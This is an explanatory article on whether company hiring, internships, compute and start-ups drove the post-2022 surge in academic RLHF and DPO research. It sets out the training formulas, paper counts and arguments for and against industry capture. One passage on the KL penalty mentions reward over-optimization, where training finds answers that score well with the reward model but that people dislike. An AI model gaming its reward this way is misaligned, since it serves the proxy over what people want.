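# How company hiring, internships, compute grants and start-ups influenced academic alignment research after 2022

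## What companies needed after ChatGPT and what universities began to study

Post-training is the work a developer does on a language model after its first training on large amounts of text, to make it follow instructions, suit its users or reason better. Before late 2022, it was a specialty of a few AI companies. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that owed much of its appeal to post-training, and rival companies suddenly needed people who could do the same for their own models. Over the next two years, university papers on fitting models to human preferences multiplied. The companies' need may have driven this growth, but ChatGPT also gave academics something new to study. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

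### Why a chatbot needs post-training

A language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, given the text so far, and produces a passage by repeating this step. A model trained only to do this is called a base model, and it only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, compares a base model with a post-trained one, using the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

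Both models produced the right name, but only the second could be the basis of a product. A company selling a chatbot needs it to answer directly, in a readable format, and to refuse some requests. Nobody can write down a formula for "helpful", but people can compare two answers and say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such judgments into a training signal.

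Reinforcement learning from human feedback predates the chatbot boom. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert traces the technique from a 2008 system in which people scored a software agent's actions, through work on Atari games in 2017, to language models in 2019. According to the book, much of the language-model work from 2019 to 2022 took place at AI labs that were scaling up their models. Companies therefore held much of the practical knowledge when demand for it arrived.

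### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT published in 2022, made a three-stage recipe standard.

The work begins with supervised examples, in which people write good answers to sample prompts. The developer then trains the base model to give each word of those answers a higher probability. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples. The resulting model answers questions, though not always in the way people like best.

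Next comes the reward model, a second model that scores how much people would like an answer. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one; InstructGPT used around 100,000 comparisons. The training rests on a simple formula for the chance that one answer beats another:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\phi$ the reward model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made.

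In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot itself generates answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the kinds of answer that scored well. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

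where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)]$ is the average score of its answers $y$. The second term is a penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from the supervised stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty the procedure tends to go wrong, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Enough optimization pressure turns up answers that score well and that people dislike, a failure known as over-optimization.

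All this takes money and experienced staff. The online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says good preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and calls collecting it one of the most opaque parts of the process. Developers must write detailed instructions for annotators and repeat the work as the model changes, usually through data contractors. Companies that entered the market after ChatGPT were therefore short of people with experience of this work, and could not learn much of it from published papers.

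### What direct preference optimization removed

In 2023 a group at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches for the same goal by a shorter route. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective above. For any given reward $r$, the best possible model $\pi^*$ has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

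The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. Rearranged, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for each preference pair:

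$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ have the same meanings as before. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second, $\rho_\theta(y)$, is how many times more likely training has made the answer. $\beta$ again controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles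 the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one, the loss drops to about 0.63.

DPO removed the separate reward model, the generation of new answers during training, and the reinforcement learning loop. It kept the supervised stage and the preference pairs, so somebody still had to collect the data. Lambert describes it as far simpler and cheaper to run, with about 80% or more of the final performance, though that figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) is less favorable. It says that DPO fits a fixed dataset about as well as RLHF with PPO but generalizes less well, and that PPO usually does better in the strongest commercial models if the developer has mastered the more sophisticated techniques it requires.

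The trade was attractive to university groups because a student with an existing dataset and a modest number of processors could now run a complete preference-training experiment, and could propose a new method by changing a term in a one-line formula. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* refers to hundreds of improved versions within a year. It gives no count to support this, but the claim would seem plausible to people who followed the field in 2024.

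*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes considerable research beyond DPO variants, including other alternatives to PPO and work on how to frame the task and enlarge the datasets. Statisticians also contributed. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) recounts a proof that, if rewards follow a simple linear form, a variant of a classical estimation method can learn from close to the smallest possible number of comparisons. Other researchers later extended the result to more general rewards and to preferences from several parties. Product teams probably weren't waiting for that theorem, which is a reason not to treat every paper in the area as an answer to a company's problem.

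### What "alignment" meant in these papers

Most of this research was called "alignment". In the older literature on AI safety, the word often meant ensuring that a very capable future system would pursue the goals its makers intended. In papers on language models, it came to mean a more immediate goal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, defines it as fitting a model's outputs to human expectations, and notes that the meaning has varied by field and over time. The statisticians also describe the aim as making a model's output match human preferences, mostly through RLHF.

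The meaning of "alignment" never settled completely. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) lists about a dozen things that researchers wanted to align models with, including standards, wants, intents, values and several kinds of preference. It argues that the term is a placeholder that few people could object to or put into practice.

Two attempts to classify the papers show how dominant the preference sense of alignment became, though both have flaws. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) filtered 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of language-technology papers, covering 2022 to August 2025, and kept 497 papers on alignment. They analyzed the 281 that dealt with text and had a social side. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimizing a model on preference data. The most common label for a paper's goal was "underspecified".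 Because the final selection dropped purely technical papers, 75 out of 281 probably understates the share of preference work.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure. In its Google Scholar search, RLHF, DPO and related methods made up 82.9% of alignment publications "by 2025". The search terms for that category include "instruction tuning", which covers a good deal of work that doesn't involve preferences, and the 2025 data stop in January. The overall direction is believable, but the search doesn't support a figure precise to a tenth of a percent.

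Theoretical work became a smaller share of safety research over the same years. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most abstract branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while alignment training grew along with the deployment of chat models. "Preference alignment" is the safer term for research on making models behave as people prefer, by RLHF, DPO or related methods.

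### How large the surge was and when it began

A search found no half-yearly counts of papers on RLHF and preference optimization from late 2022 to 2026, but there is a good yearly count of all language-model papers that is useful for comparison. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences and used a small open model to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was about large language models.

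| Year | Language-model papers | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | – |
| 2020 | 1,105 | +120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | +44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | +27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | +90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | +84% |

The category is broad enough to include work on BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018, so the count was already in the hundreds in 2019. Even so, growth was clearly slowing before ChatGPT, and the total then nearly doubled two years in a row. Conference papers also come out about half a year after the research, so some of the 2023 papers were already under way when ChatGPT was released.

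Language-model research grew by a factor of 3.5 from 2022 to 2024. Preference alignment would have grown by the same factor if it had kept a constant share of that research, so only growth beyond that needs an explanation specific to preferences. Company demand may have increased language-model research as a whole, but that is a separate claim. Machine learning was expanding anyway. *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou, 2024) reports that submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rose 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025.

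*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count of preference papers. It groups more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences into over 300 topics by similarity of meaning. Preference alignment passed 200 papers a year by 2025, even with that year's data incomplete. That would be around 3% of the 7,109 language-model papers of 2024, though the comparison is rough because the conferences and years differ. The true figure is probably higher, because a paper on reward models for image generation, for example, could have been grouped under another topic. Xue and colleagues describe the growth of language-model topics, including preference alignment, as exponential, but they give no 2022 figure for preference alignment, so their work can't be used to check whether it grew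 more than the 3.5-fold benchmark.

Surveys offer a cruder check. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, October 2023) drew on 95 papers, some of them from before large language models. Less than two years later, Dönmez and Falenska used a similar keyword procedure and had 497. Both surveys searched the main archive of language-technology papers, but Kirk and colleagues also drew on preprints, and the two applied different criteria. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of growth, but it would be hard to explain if the field had grown only as fast as the research around it.

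The move to language models was gradual and came before the surge in preference work. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) reports that the share of papers mentioning language models at the main language-technology conferences rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% in late 2023, by about five percentage points per conference, with no jump at ChatGPT. Preference work changed more sharply. Bao and colleagues found that their four kinds of alignment research were roughly balanced in 2022, before RLHF and related methods pulled ahead. Lambert's chronology of post-training describes 2023 as the year of simple chatbots and attempts to reproduce RLHF, and 2024 as the year in which DPO dominated openly released models. The surge in preference work therefore dates from 2023. A more exact date would have to be based on when particular methods were released, because the counts are too coarse.

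The end of the RLHF boom is easier to see, at least in its share of papers. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 13,388 papers that Hugging Face users had voted notable, about 2–3% of the preprints posted in the years it covered. RLHF featured in about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024. By early 2025, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm now closely tied to reasoning models, featured in about 65%, and much of the field had moved to rewards that a computer can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. A sample based on popularity exaggerates fashions, and the number of RLHF papers may have risen even as their share fell. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) identifies 6,939 reinforcement learning papers between January 2025 and June 2026 but does not separate preference work from the rest, so it does not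 settle whether the number fell.

Universities wrote a growing share of language-model papers. In the data of Xia and colleagues, Google ranked first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. Companies still had a strong interest in safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), safety and reliability account for 20% of corporate papers on generative AI and 14% of academic ones, and the corporate safety papers cluster in testing and alignment. Companies and academics would share interests in this way if companies led academics, but equally if both were reacting to the same new models.

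### Four channels and what each can do

Companies' needs can influence what university researchers study through at least four channels. Jobs draw students to topics they hope will get them hired. Internships and joint papers (those with at least one university author and one company author) involve academics in working on problems alongside company staff. Companies also give academics free use of their cloud computers or models, usually up to a set value. Start-ups give academics their own commercial stake in a topic.

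A researcher's contact with a company through an internship, compute grant or other channel does not show how that contact affected their research. For example, a doctoral student might publish a paper on reward models in 2024 after a summer at an AI company, whether or not the summer influenced her choice of topic.

The internship may have steered Ana to a topic she would not otherwise have chosen, if she had planned a thesis on robot grasping, the company put her on reward models, and she never went back to robots. Or the company may have selected her from several hundred applicants because she had been studying how machines learn from human comparisons since 2021. In that case the paper, or one much like it, would have appeared without the company. Or the company may have enabled the work, if she had already designed the whole experiment but her laboratory owned four graphics processors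 and the company let her use two hundred. Ana would then have chosen the topic herself, but the paper's existence, or its scale, would have depended on the company.

A bibliographer would see the same record whether a company steered, selected or enabled Ana: a preference-alignment paper with a student author and a company affiliation or acknowledgement. The cases differ in what she would have done without the company. If it steered her, she would have written about robots, whereas if it selected her, she would have written about reward models anyway. If it enabled her, she would have written a smaller paper on the same subject or waited until she could afford the computing time. A count of company ties among preference papers combines all three cases, so it can be very high even where companies changed nobody's mind about what to study.

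The categories can overlap. If a company gives computing time only to projects on preference training, and Ana has two equally appealing ideas, the offer may enable one and steer her away from the other. Steering can also happen without any contact. A student who reads job advertisements in 2023, drops robotics for RLHF and never gets an interview has still changed topic because of company demand, but that influence will not appear in any affiliation or acknowledgment. A tally of company ties would miss that student, and would wrongly count Ana if the company had merely selected her.

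## The case that company demand set the academic agenda

The case for company influence starts from the fact that by 2022 companies, rather than universities, held most of the data, computing power and expertise needed to train language models. If a professor's students hoped for company jobs and the laboratory relied on company models, those ties could lead the professor to change topic without anyone ordering it.

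### Who held the data, machines and people

The most familiar evidence comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Eastwood's *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a follow-up by the same research group, both report its main figures. Companies recruited nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Life-science companies recruited 30% to 40% of new PhDs in their field over the same period. Company hiring of AI professors rose eightfold from 2006. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. They still built 90% of notable models in 2024, a somewhat different measure, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

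Companies and universities share research more evenly in some fields than in AI. Thompson gives the example of pharmaceuticals, where the split is roughly equal. Universities can afford to look for new drug targets, and companies pay for the clinical trials. AI has no such division of labor, because the same model can be both a scientific advance and the core of a product. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and companies started using it almost immediately. Whoever leads the applied work therefore also strongly influences the basic research.

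According to Ahmed, this influence reaches individual researchers through benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare methods. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. Ahmed told Eastwood that if industry's benchmarks win, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow industry's lead than to think differently. Reviewers like to see a new method beat the best existing score. If a company's model holds that score, the easiest way to compete is to start from the same model and work on the same task, which a student can do without ever meeting anyone from the company.

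This is a plausible account of how topics might shift, but the hiring and model figures don't measure topics at all.

### How heavily academics relied on company work

Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, come closer to measuring what researchers did. They drew 100 of the 829 main papers at EMNLP 2022, a leading language-technology conference, and read each one to identify the main models and datasets it used and the main earlier results it tried to beat. They found that 87 papers used at least one pre-trained model, which somebody else had already trained on a large dataset. Companies produce nearly all of these models. Purely academic teams used them about as often, in 43 of 50 papers. The sample also contained 73 claims to a new best result, which fits Ahmed's account of what it takes to publish.

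Companies' work appeared among these key citations at least three times as often as expected. The expected rate was the share of papers with a company author in the field's main archive, which was 13.3% in 2022. That rate is low for this conference, where 44 of the 100 sampled papers had a company author by the survey's count. Companies accounted for a majority of the key citations to work from 2022, which is far above 13.3% but may be only slightly above 44%.

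Researchers can also use a company's model without working on the company's problems. A linguist can use Google's BERT to study Icelandic grammar, and Google has no obvious stake in the result. Aitken and colleagues warn that their survey does not prove capture, by which they mean private industry using its influence to affect the direction and findings of research. To prove capture, they write, a study would have to show that reliance on companies changed the questions researchers asked or how they discussed the answers. They suggest comparing periods or branches of the field where companies had a large presence with those where they had a small one.

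### Tobacco money and military money

Critics of the technology industry have looked for evidence of how this kind of influence works in older cases, such as tobacco in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). From 1954, American cigarette makers paid for independent research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million. Much of the science was good, but the people who awarded the grants, more often lawyers than scientists, refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred safer subjects, such as the basic biology of cancer. Scientists who needed grants could see which questions the council would fund and write their proposals to match.

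Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies now act as a "pseudo-granting body" in the same way. They could establish the funding of 149 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, of whom 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. They could not classify another 118, so the true share could be as low as 29%. The share with such funding was 58% both among professors working on AI (48 of 83) and among those who had written about the ethics of AI (19 of 33). Company money was widespread in these departments, but the figures don't show that it went to one topic more than another.

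The argument doesn't depend on bad intentions. Litigation exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have similar ones. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla says that companies are not evil "per se" and follow the profit motive like any other business.

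Tobacco is an awkward comparison for preference alignment, though. Cigarette makers paid to keep scientists away from a question that threatened them, whereas AI companies wanted more research on training models from preferences. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves think company funding is probably more acceptable for technical problems, and most preference alignment is technical. The better parallel is the cancer biology, which was useful and suited the funder but may have drawn people away from subjects that didn't. Something similar may have happened in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the research it examined had industry ties. The ties were especially common in work on how users share misinformation and rare in work on the platforms' own dynamics. But the companies could have produced that pattern by backing people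 who already studied misinformation.

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) compares tech companies' influence on AI research to the American military's influence on science during the Cold War. This comparison suits preference alignment better, since the military paid for research it wanted done. Whittaker argues that the celebrated advances in AI during the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from a fundamental scientific breakthrough. If that is right, academics who want to study the most advanced systems need resources that a few companies own. In later posts, Whittaker says they can either pay full price for computing or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a company through a dual affiliation or a job. This matters even if nobody tampers with results, because researchers will tend to pick questions they can answer with the computing available to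 them.

More recent critics state this view more firmly. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes corporate influence over the direction of AI research as "cemented", partly through the companies' dominant presence at conferences. In *Irresponsible AI*, Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) note that seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had corporate affiliations in 2025. They conclude that large companies heavily influence the research agenda, but their examples are ever-larger models and general-purpose systems. Hardly any of this literature is about preference alignment, and Whittaker and the Abdallas wrote before ChatGPT existed.

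The exception is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which counts post-training as alignment. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six American universities it tracks, and concludes that these companies now drive the research agenda. Citations are weak evidence for that, because anyone who trains a model with RLHF is likely to cite InstructGPT, whatever drew them to the subject. The paper also attributes companies' interest in alignment partly to fears of human extinction from AI, which it says spread through the companies and eventually reached universities. If those fears directed academics towards alignment, demand for chatbots explains less of their interest in it.

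### The argument in four steps

Applied to the surge in preference alignment, the case runs as follows:

1. After the release of ChatGPT, companies suddenly needed many more people who could do post-training.
2. Students and faculty depended on companies for jobs, research money and computing power.
3. Academic topics moved towards what the companies needed.
4. Therefore company demand moved them.

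Dependence is the most important of the four and the best documented. Without it, the companies' need and the academics' change of topic are just two things that happened at about the same time. But dependence was in place well before the surge. The PhD figures stop in 2020, and the EMNLP papers were written before ChatGPT came out. A condition that had held for years can't explain why preference alignment took off in 2023, so the sudden rise in demand has to account for the timing. Salaries and job advertisements are the natural place to look for that rise.

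The claim that academic topics moved towards companies' needs is more convincing for the subject as a whole than for the methods. Academics wrote many papers on variants of DPO, while PPO usually remained the better choice for the strongest commercial models. A defender could reply that companies were short of people more than papers. A student who invents a variant of DPO that nobody adopts has still learned to handle preference data and train a language model, and may well get hired for those skills. That seems right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any paper on language models could count as preparation for a job.

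The conclusion is the weakest step in the argument. ChatGPT's release raised company demand and gave academics something new to study at the same time, so the first three statements can all be true even if demand didn't change anyone's research. Supporting the conclusion would require comparing academics who could study the same new models but had different amounts to gain from pleasing companies.

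### Did companies choose the topics or change the rewards?

The claim that companies set the agenda has a strong version and a modest one. In the strong version, companies chose the topics by assigning interns to work on reward models, funding proposals about preference data while rejecting others, or lending computers only for certain kinds of project. In the modest version, companies changed how valuable a topic was to a researcher, and academics made their own choices in response. For example, a student who notices that friends with RLHF papers are getting job interviews has enough reason to work on RLHF.

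Companies can also influence a field without changing any researcher's views. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose work already suits their interests and otherwise leave them alone. The money helps those researchers publish, which helps them win promotion, and their approach gains prestige.

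Suppose that 10 of 100 professors study preference alignment and that every professor takes on one new student a year. One new student in ten then enters the subject. If company money pays for those ten professors to take on three students each, the subject gets 30 of the 120 new students, or one in four, although no professor has changed topic. The money selects among professors, but it may in effect steer students who would have picked another subject if places had been available. This selection is also slow, because students take years to train and promotions take longer. It could have helped to sustain the surge, but it could hardly have started one within a year of ChatGPT's release.

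The two versions imply different timing. If companies chose the topics, changes should follow particular company decisions, with preference papers increasing some months after a call for proposals or a summer of internships and decreasing among the same groups when a program ends. If companies only changed the rewards, topics should shift as academics see signs of those rewards, such as job advertisements, other people's offers and citations. Students close to the job market should change topics before tenured professors, and academics should leave a topic when companies do. The turn from RLHF towards reasoning in early 2025 fits that last prediction, but it coincided with new reasoning models that academics had their own reasons to study, which is the same difficulty as with ChatGPT.

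Researchers without company ties provide a better test. The strong version predicts that they mostly kept their old topics or came to preference alignment late by imitating others, so it can explain most of the surge only if most of the academics involved had company ties. Direct funding was not common enough for that when the surge began. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgments to trace funding at ten leading AI conferences and found that 9% of papers had company funding in 2022, down from 11% in 2020. Acknowledgments miss some funding, and the data end just as ChatGPT appeared. Still, companies would have had to expand their grants enormously to determine most academics' topics through funding. Joint papers don't obviously supply the missing ties either, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found surprisingly little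 co-authorship between the five companies and six universities it studied.

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) examined about 9,000 papers with public code from four areas of AI to see whether academics in general had adopted companies' ways of working. Teams that mixed university and company authors resembled company teams in their research questions and practices. Purely academic teams, which wrote most of the papers, still differed considerably from both. The strong version predicts roughly this difference between academics with and without company ties, but the result also implies that company influence had not spread through the whole field. The mixed teams may have formed because their academic members already shared the companies' interests. The sample also covers much more of AI than preference alignment.

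The modest version predicts that researchers without company ties also moved into the subject, as long as they wanted what companies were offering. The view that academics would have taken up the subject anyway also predicts that unconnected researchers moved. Finding many of them in the surge would therefore count against the strong version but would not favor the modest one over this rival. Distinguishing those two views requires comparing unconnected researchers with one another, such as a final-year doctoral student who hopes to join an AI company and a tenured professor with a secure public grant who has no intention of leaving. Neither has ever had company money, and both can download the same models. If company rewards mattered, such students should have turned to preference alignment sooner and in greater proportion than such professors, even after allowing for students changing topics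 more easily. None of these studies separates the two groups.

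## The case that academics would have studied it anyway

A tenured professor who wanted nothing from a company could still have had good reasons to study preference alignment in 2023. ChatGPT was new and strange, researchers in several disciplines already knew the mathematics of learning from comparisons, and a few people with modest equipment could test an idea and publish it. On this view, academic work on the subject would have surged even if AI companies had hired nobody. In a stronger version of this argument, the influence ran from universities to companies, which adopted methods that academics had invented and then hired the inventors.

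### The reasons academics gave

In April 2023, Goldberg (2023), a language-technology professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, wrote that he had been puzzled about why reinforcement learning should train a chatbot better than imitating good answers. Imitation is easier, and it seemed to work well. He was unconvinced by a common defense of reinforcement learning, that imitation penalizes a model for phrasing a correct answer differently.

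The argument Goldberg found decisive concerns questions of fact. Suppose the training examples include an obscure question with its correct answer. If the model has already learned that fact, imitation trains it to retrieve what it has learned. If it hasn't, imitation trains it to answer confidently anyway, and so to make things up. The trainer can't tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and over many attempts invented ones score badly. Goldberg also described a problem this leaves open, which is that the trainer can't reward a model for answering "I don't know" if it never does.

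A researcher can find that problem interesting without wanting to work at OpenAI. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) makes the same point about language models in general, treating them as phenomena that researchers do not fully understand and comparing their study to sciences such as biology and chemistry. It notes that most researchers could not train large models from scratch but were "excited to contribute to their study".

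Other academics recognized mathematics from their own fields in alignment research. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, introduce alignment to signal-processing engineers, who specialize in recovering information from noisy measurements. They call alignment a young field with many unsolved theoretical problems and compare learning a reward model from people's choices to reconstructing a signal from data. They also trace the reward model to the study of discrete choice, which began with research on how people tell similar sensations apart and choose between forms of city transport.

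In that literature, a person sees the value of each option with some random error. In the notation of reward models, the person picks answer $y_w$ over $y_l$ when

$$r(x,y_w)+\varepsilon_w > r(x,y_l)+\varepsilon_l$$

where $\varepsilon_w$ and $\varepsilon_l$ are the errors. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard lopsided bell curve, the probability of this choice works out as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. That is the formula behind the reward model in RLHF, known as the Bradley–Terry model. In a related theory, a person maximizes expected reward minus a cost for departing from a default habit. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that cost, the solution is the expression from which DPO starts. An economist who opened the RLHF papers in 2023 would have known both of the central equations already.

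*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, points to other older problems related to its own, including the dueling bandit, in which an algorithm learns only from comparisons between options. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best option, so theorists look for a "von Neumann winner", a strategy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. Levine's *Offline RL and Large Language Models* approaches language models from reinforcement learning and control theory, and describes them as models of people, or most literally of the keys people press.

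The DPO paper also gives a practical motive: RLHF was complex, often unstable and expensive to run. A company would have had the same engineering complaint.

Statements like these are weak evidence about motives. Authors rarely write that they chose a topic to get a job, and a tutorial from October 2026 cannot show why people moved in 2023. One of that tutorial's nine authors works at Google DeepMind. Company researchers also do theoretical work. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Apple researchers, proves an exact formula for the largest gain in reward that any method can achieve for a given amount of drift from the original model. In its tests, generating several answers and keeping the best came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A university theorist could easily have written the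 same paper, so an abstract topic reveals little about why somebody chose it.

### What a small group could do

*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) asked researchers whether academics were "screwed" now that companies had so much more computing power. Most said no. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam thought the engineering of ever-larger models might be best left to companies, while universities could do better on fundamental and exploratory problems. Alex Smola, who worked at a start-up, listed better optimization algorithms among the things academics could still do. DPO is a good example of such work. It had six authors, relied on a mathematical shortcut, and was tested on models of at most 6 billion parameters.

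Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon drew a comparison with web search that fits this case less well. Academics once did the most exciting work on search, but after Google's rise their research lagged far behind and they moved on to other subjects. In preference alignment, academics crowded in even though companies were ahead. One likely reason is that they could download a language model to experiment on, whereas they had no copy of Google's search engine.

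This view relies most on a rival cause, the availability of free model weights and cheap methods. When Meta, Mistral and others released the weights of their models (the numbers that a model learns in training), university groups could skip the most expensive stage. DPO made preference training cheaper, and *Large Language Models* (2026) describes quantized low-rank adaptation (QLoRA), which reduces the memory that fine-tuning requires. In *GAW-PO* (2026), one preference-training run on an open model with 7 billion parameters took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), each DPO run took five hours on six processors. At an assumed rent of $4 per processor-hour, either run costs less than $200. Those processors were not on sale in early 2023, and older ones would have taken longer, but many laboratories could still have afforded the runs. The timing also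 fits. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that people needed until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, and that models released that fall, including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, "opened the floodgates". This explains the many DPO variants of 2024 better than it explains the first months of the surge. Free weights also made many other subjects cheaper to study, so they cannot explain by themselves why so many academics chose preferences.

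### Methods that companies took from universities

The second version of the case depends on what companies did with academic work, for which their own technical reports are good evidence. Rafailov and colleagues, all at Stanford, released DPO in May 2023, and the French company Mistral was using it within about seven months. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat model that Mistral trained on supervised examples and then with DPO. In late December 2023, the model ranked above every other open model on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers.

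Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs an online AI school, took DPO as proof that universities could still lead. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, written a few weeks after DPO was presented at a conference, he cited its use in Mixtral and argued that deep thinking with modest equipment could achieve a lot.

Meta tested DPO at a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each using supervised examples and then DPO. The largest model had 405 billion parameters, nearly seventy times as many as the largest in the Stanford experiments. Meta's researchers also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. This conflicts with the case for well-tuned PPO in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*. Meta describes the comparison briefly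 and gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how well the company had tuned PPO.

Other companies followed. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), also from July, describes DPO in two stages. The first used a fixed set of preference pairs. In the second, the model wrote several new answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the model was trained on that pair with DPO. The Chinese start-up 01.AI did much the same, with 16 answers per prompt, according to its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). Mistral was still using DPO in January 2026. Its *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that DPO on newly written answers matched human preferences significantly better than training on a fixed set.

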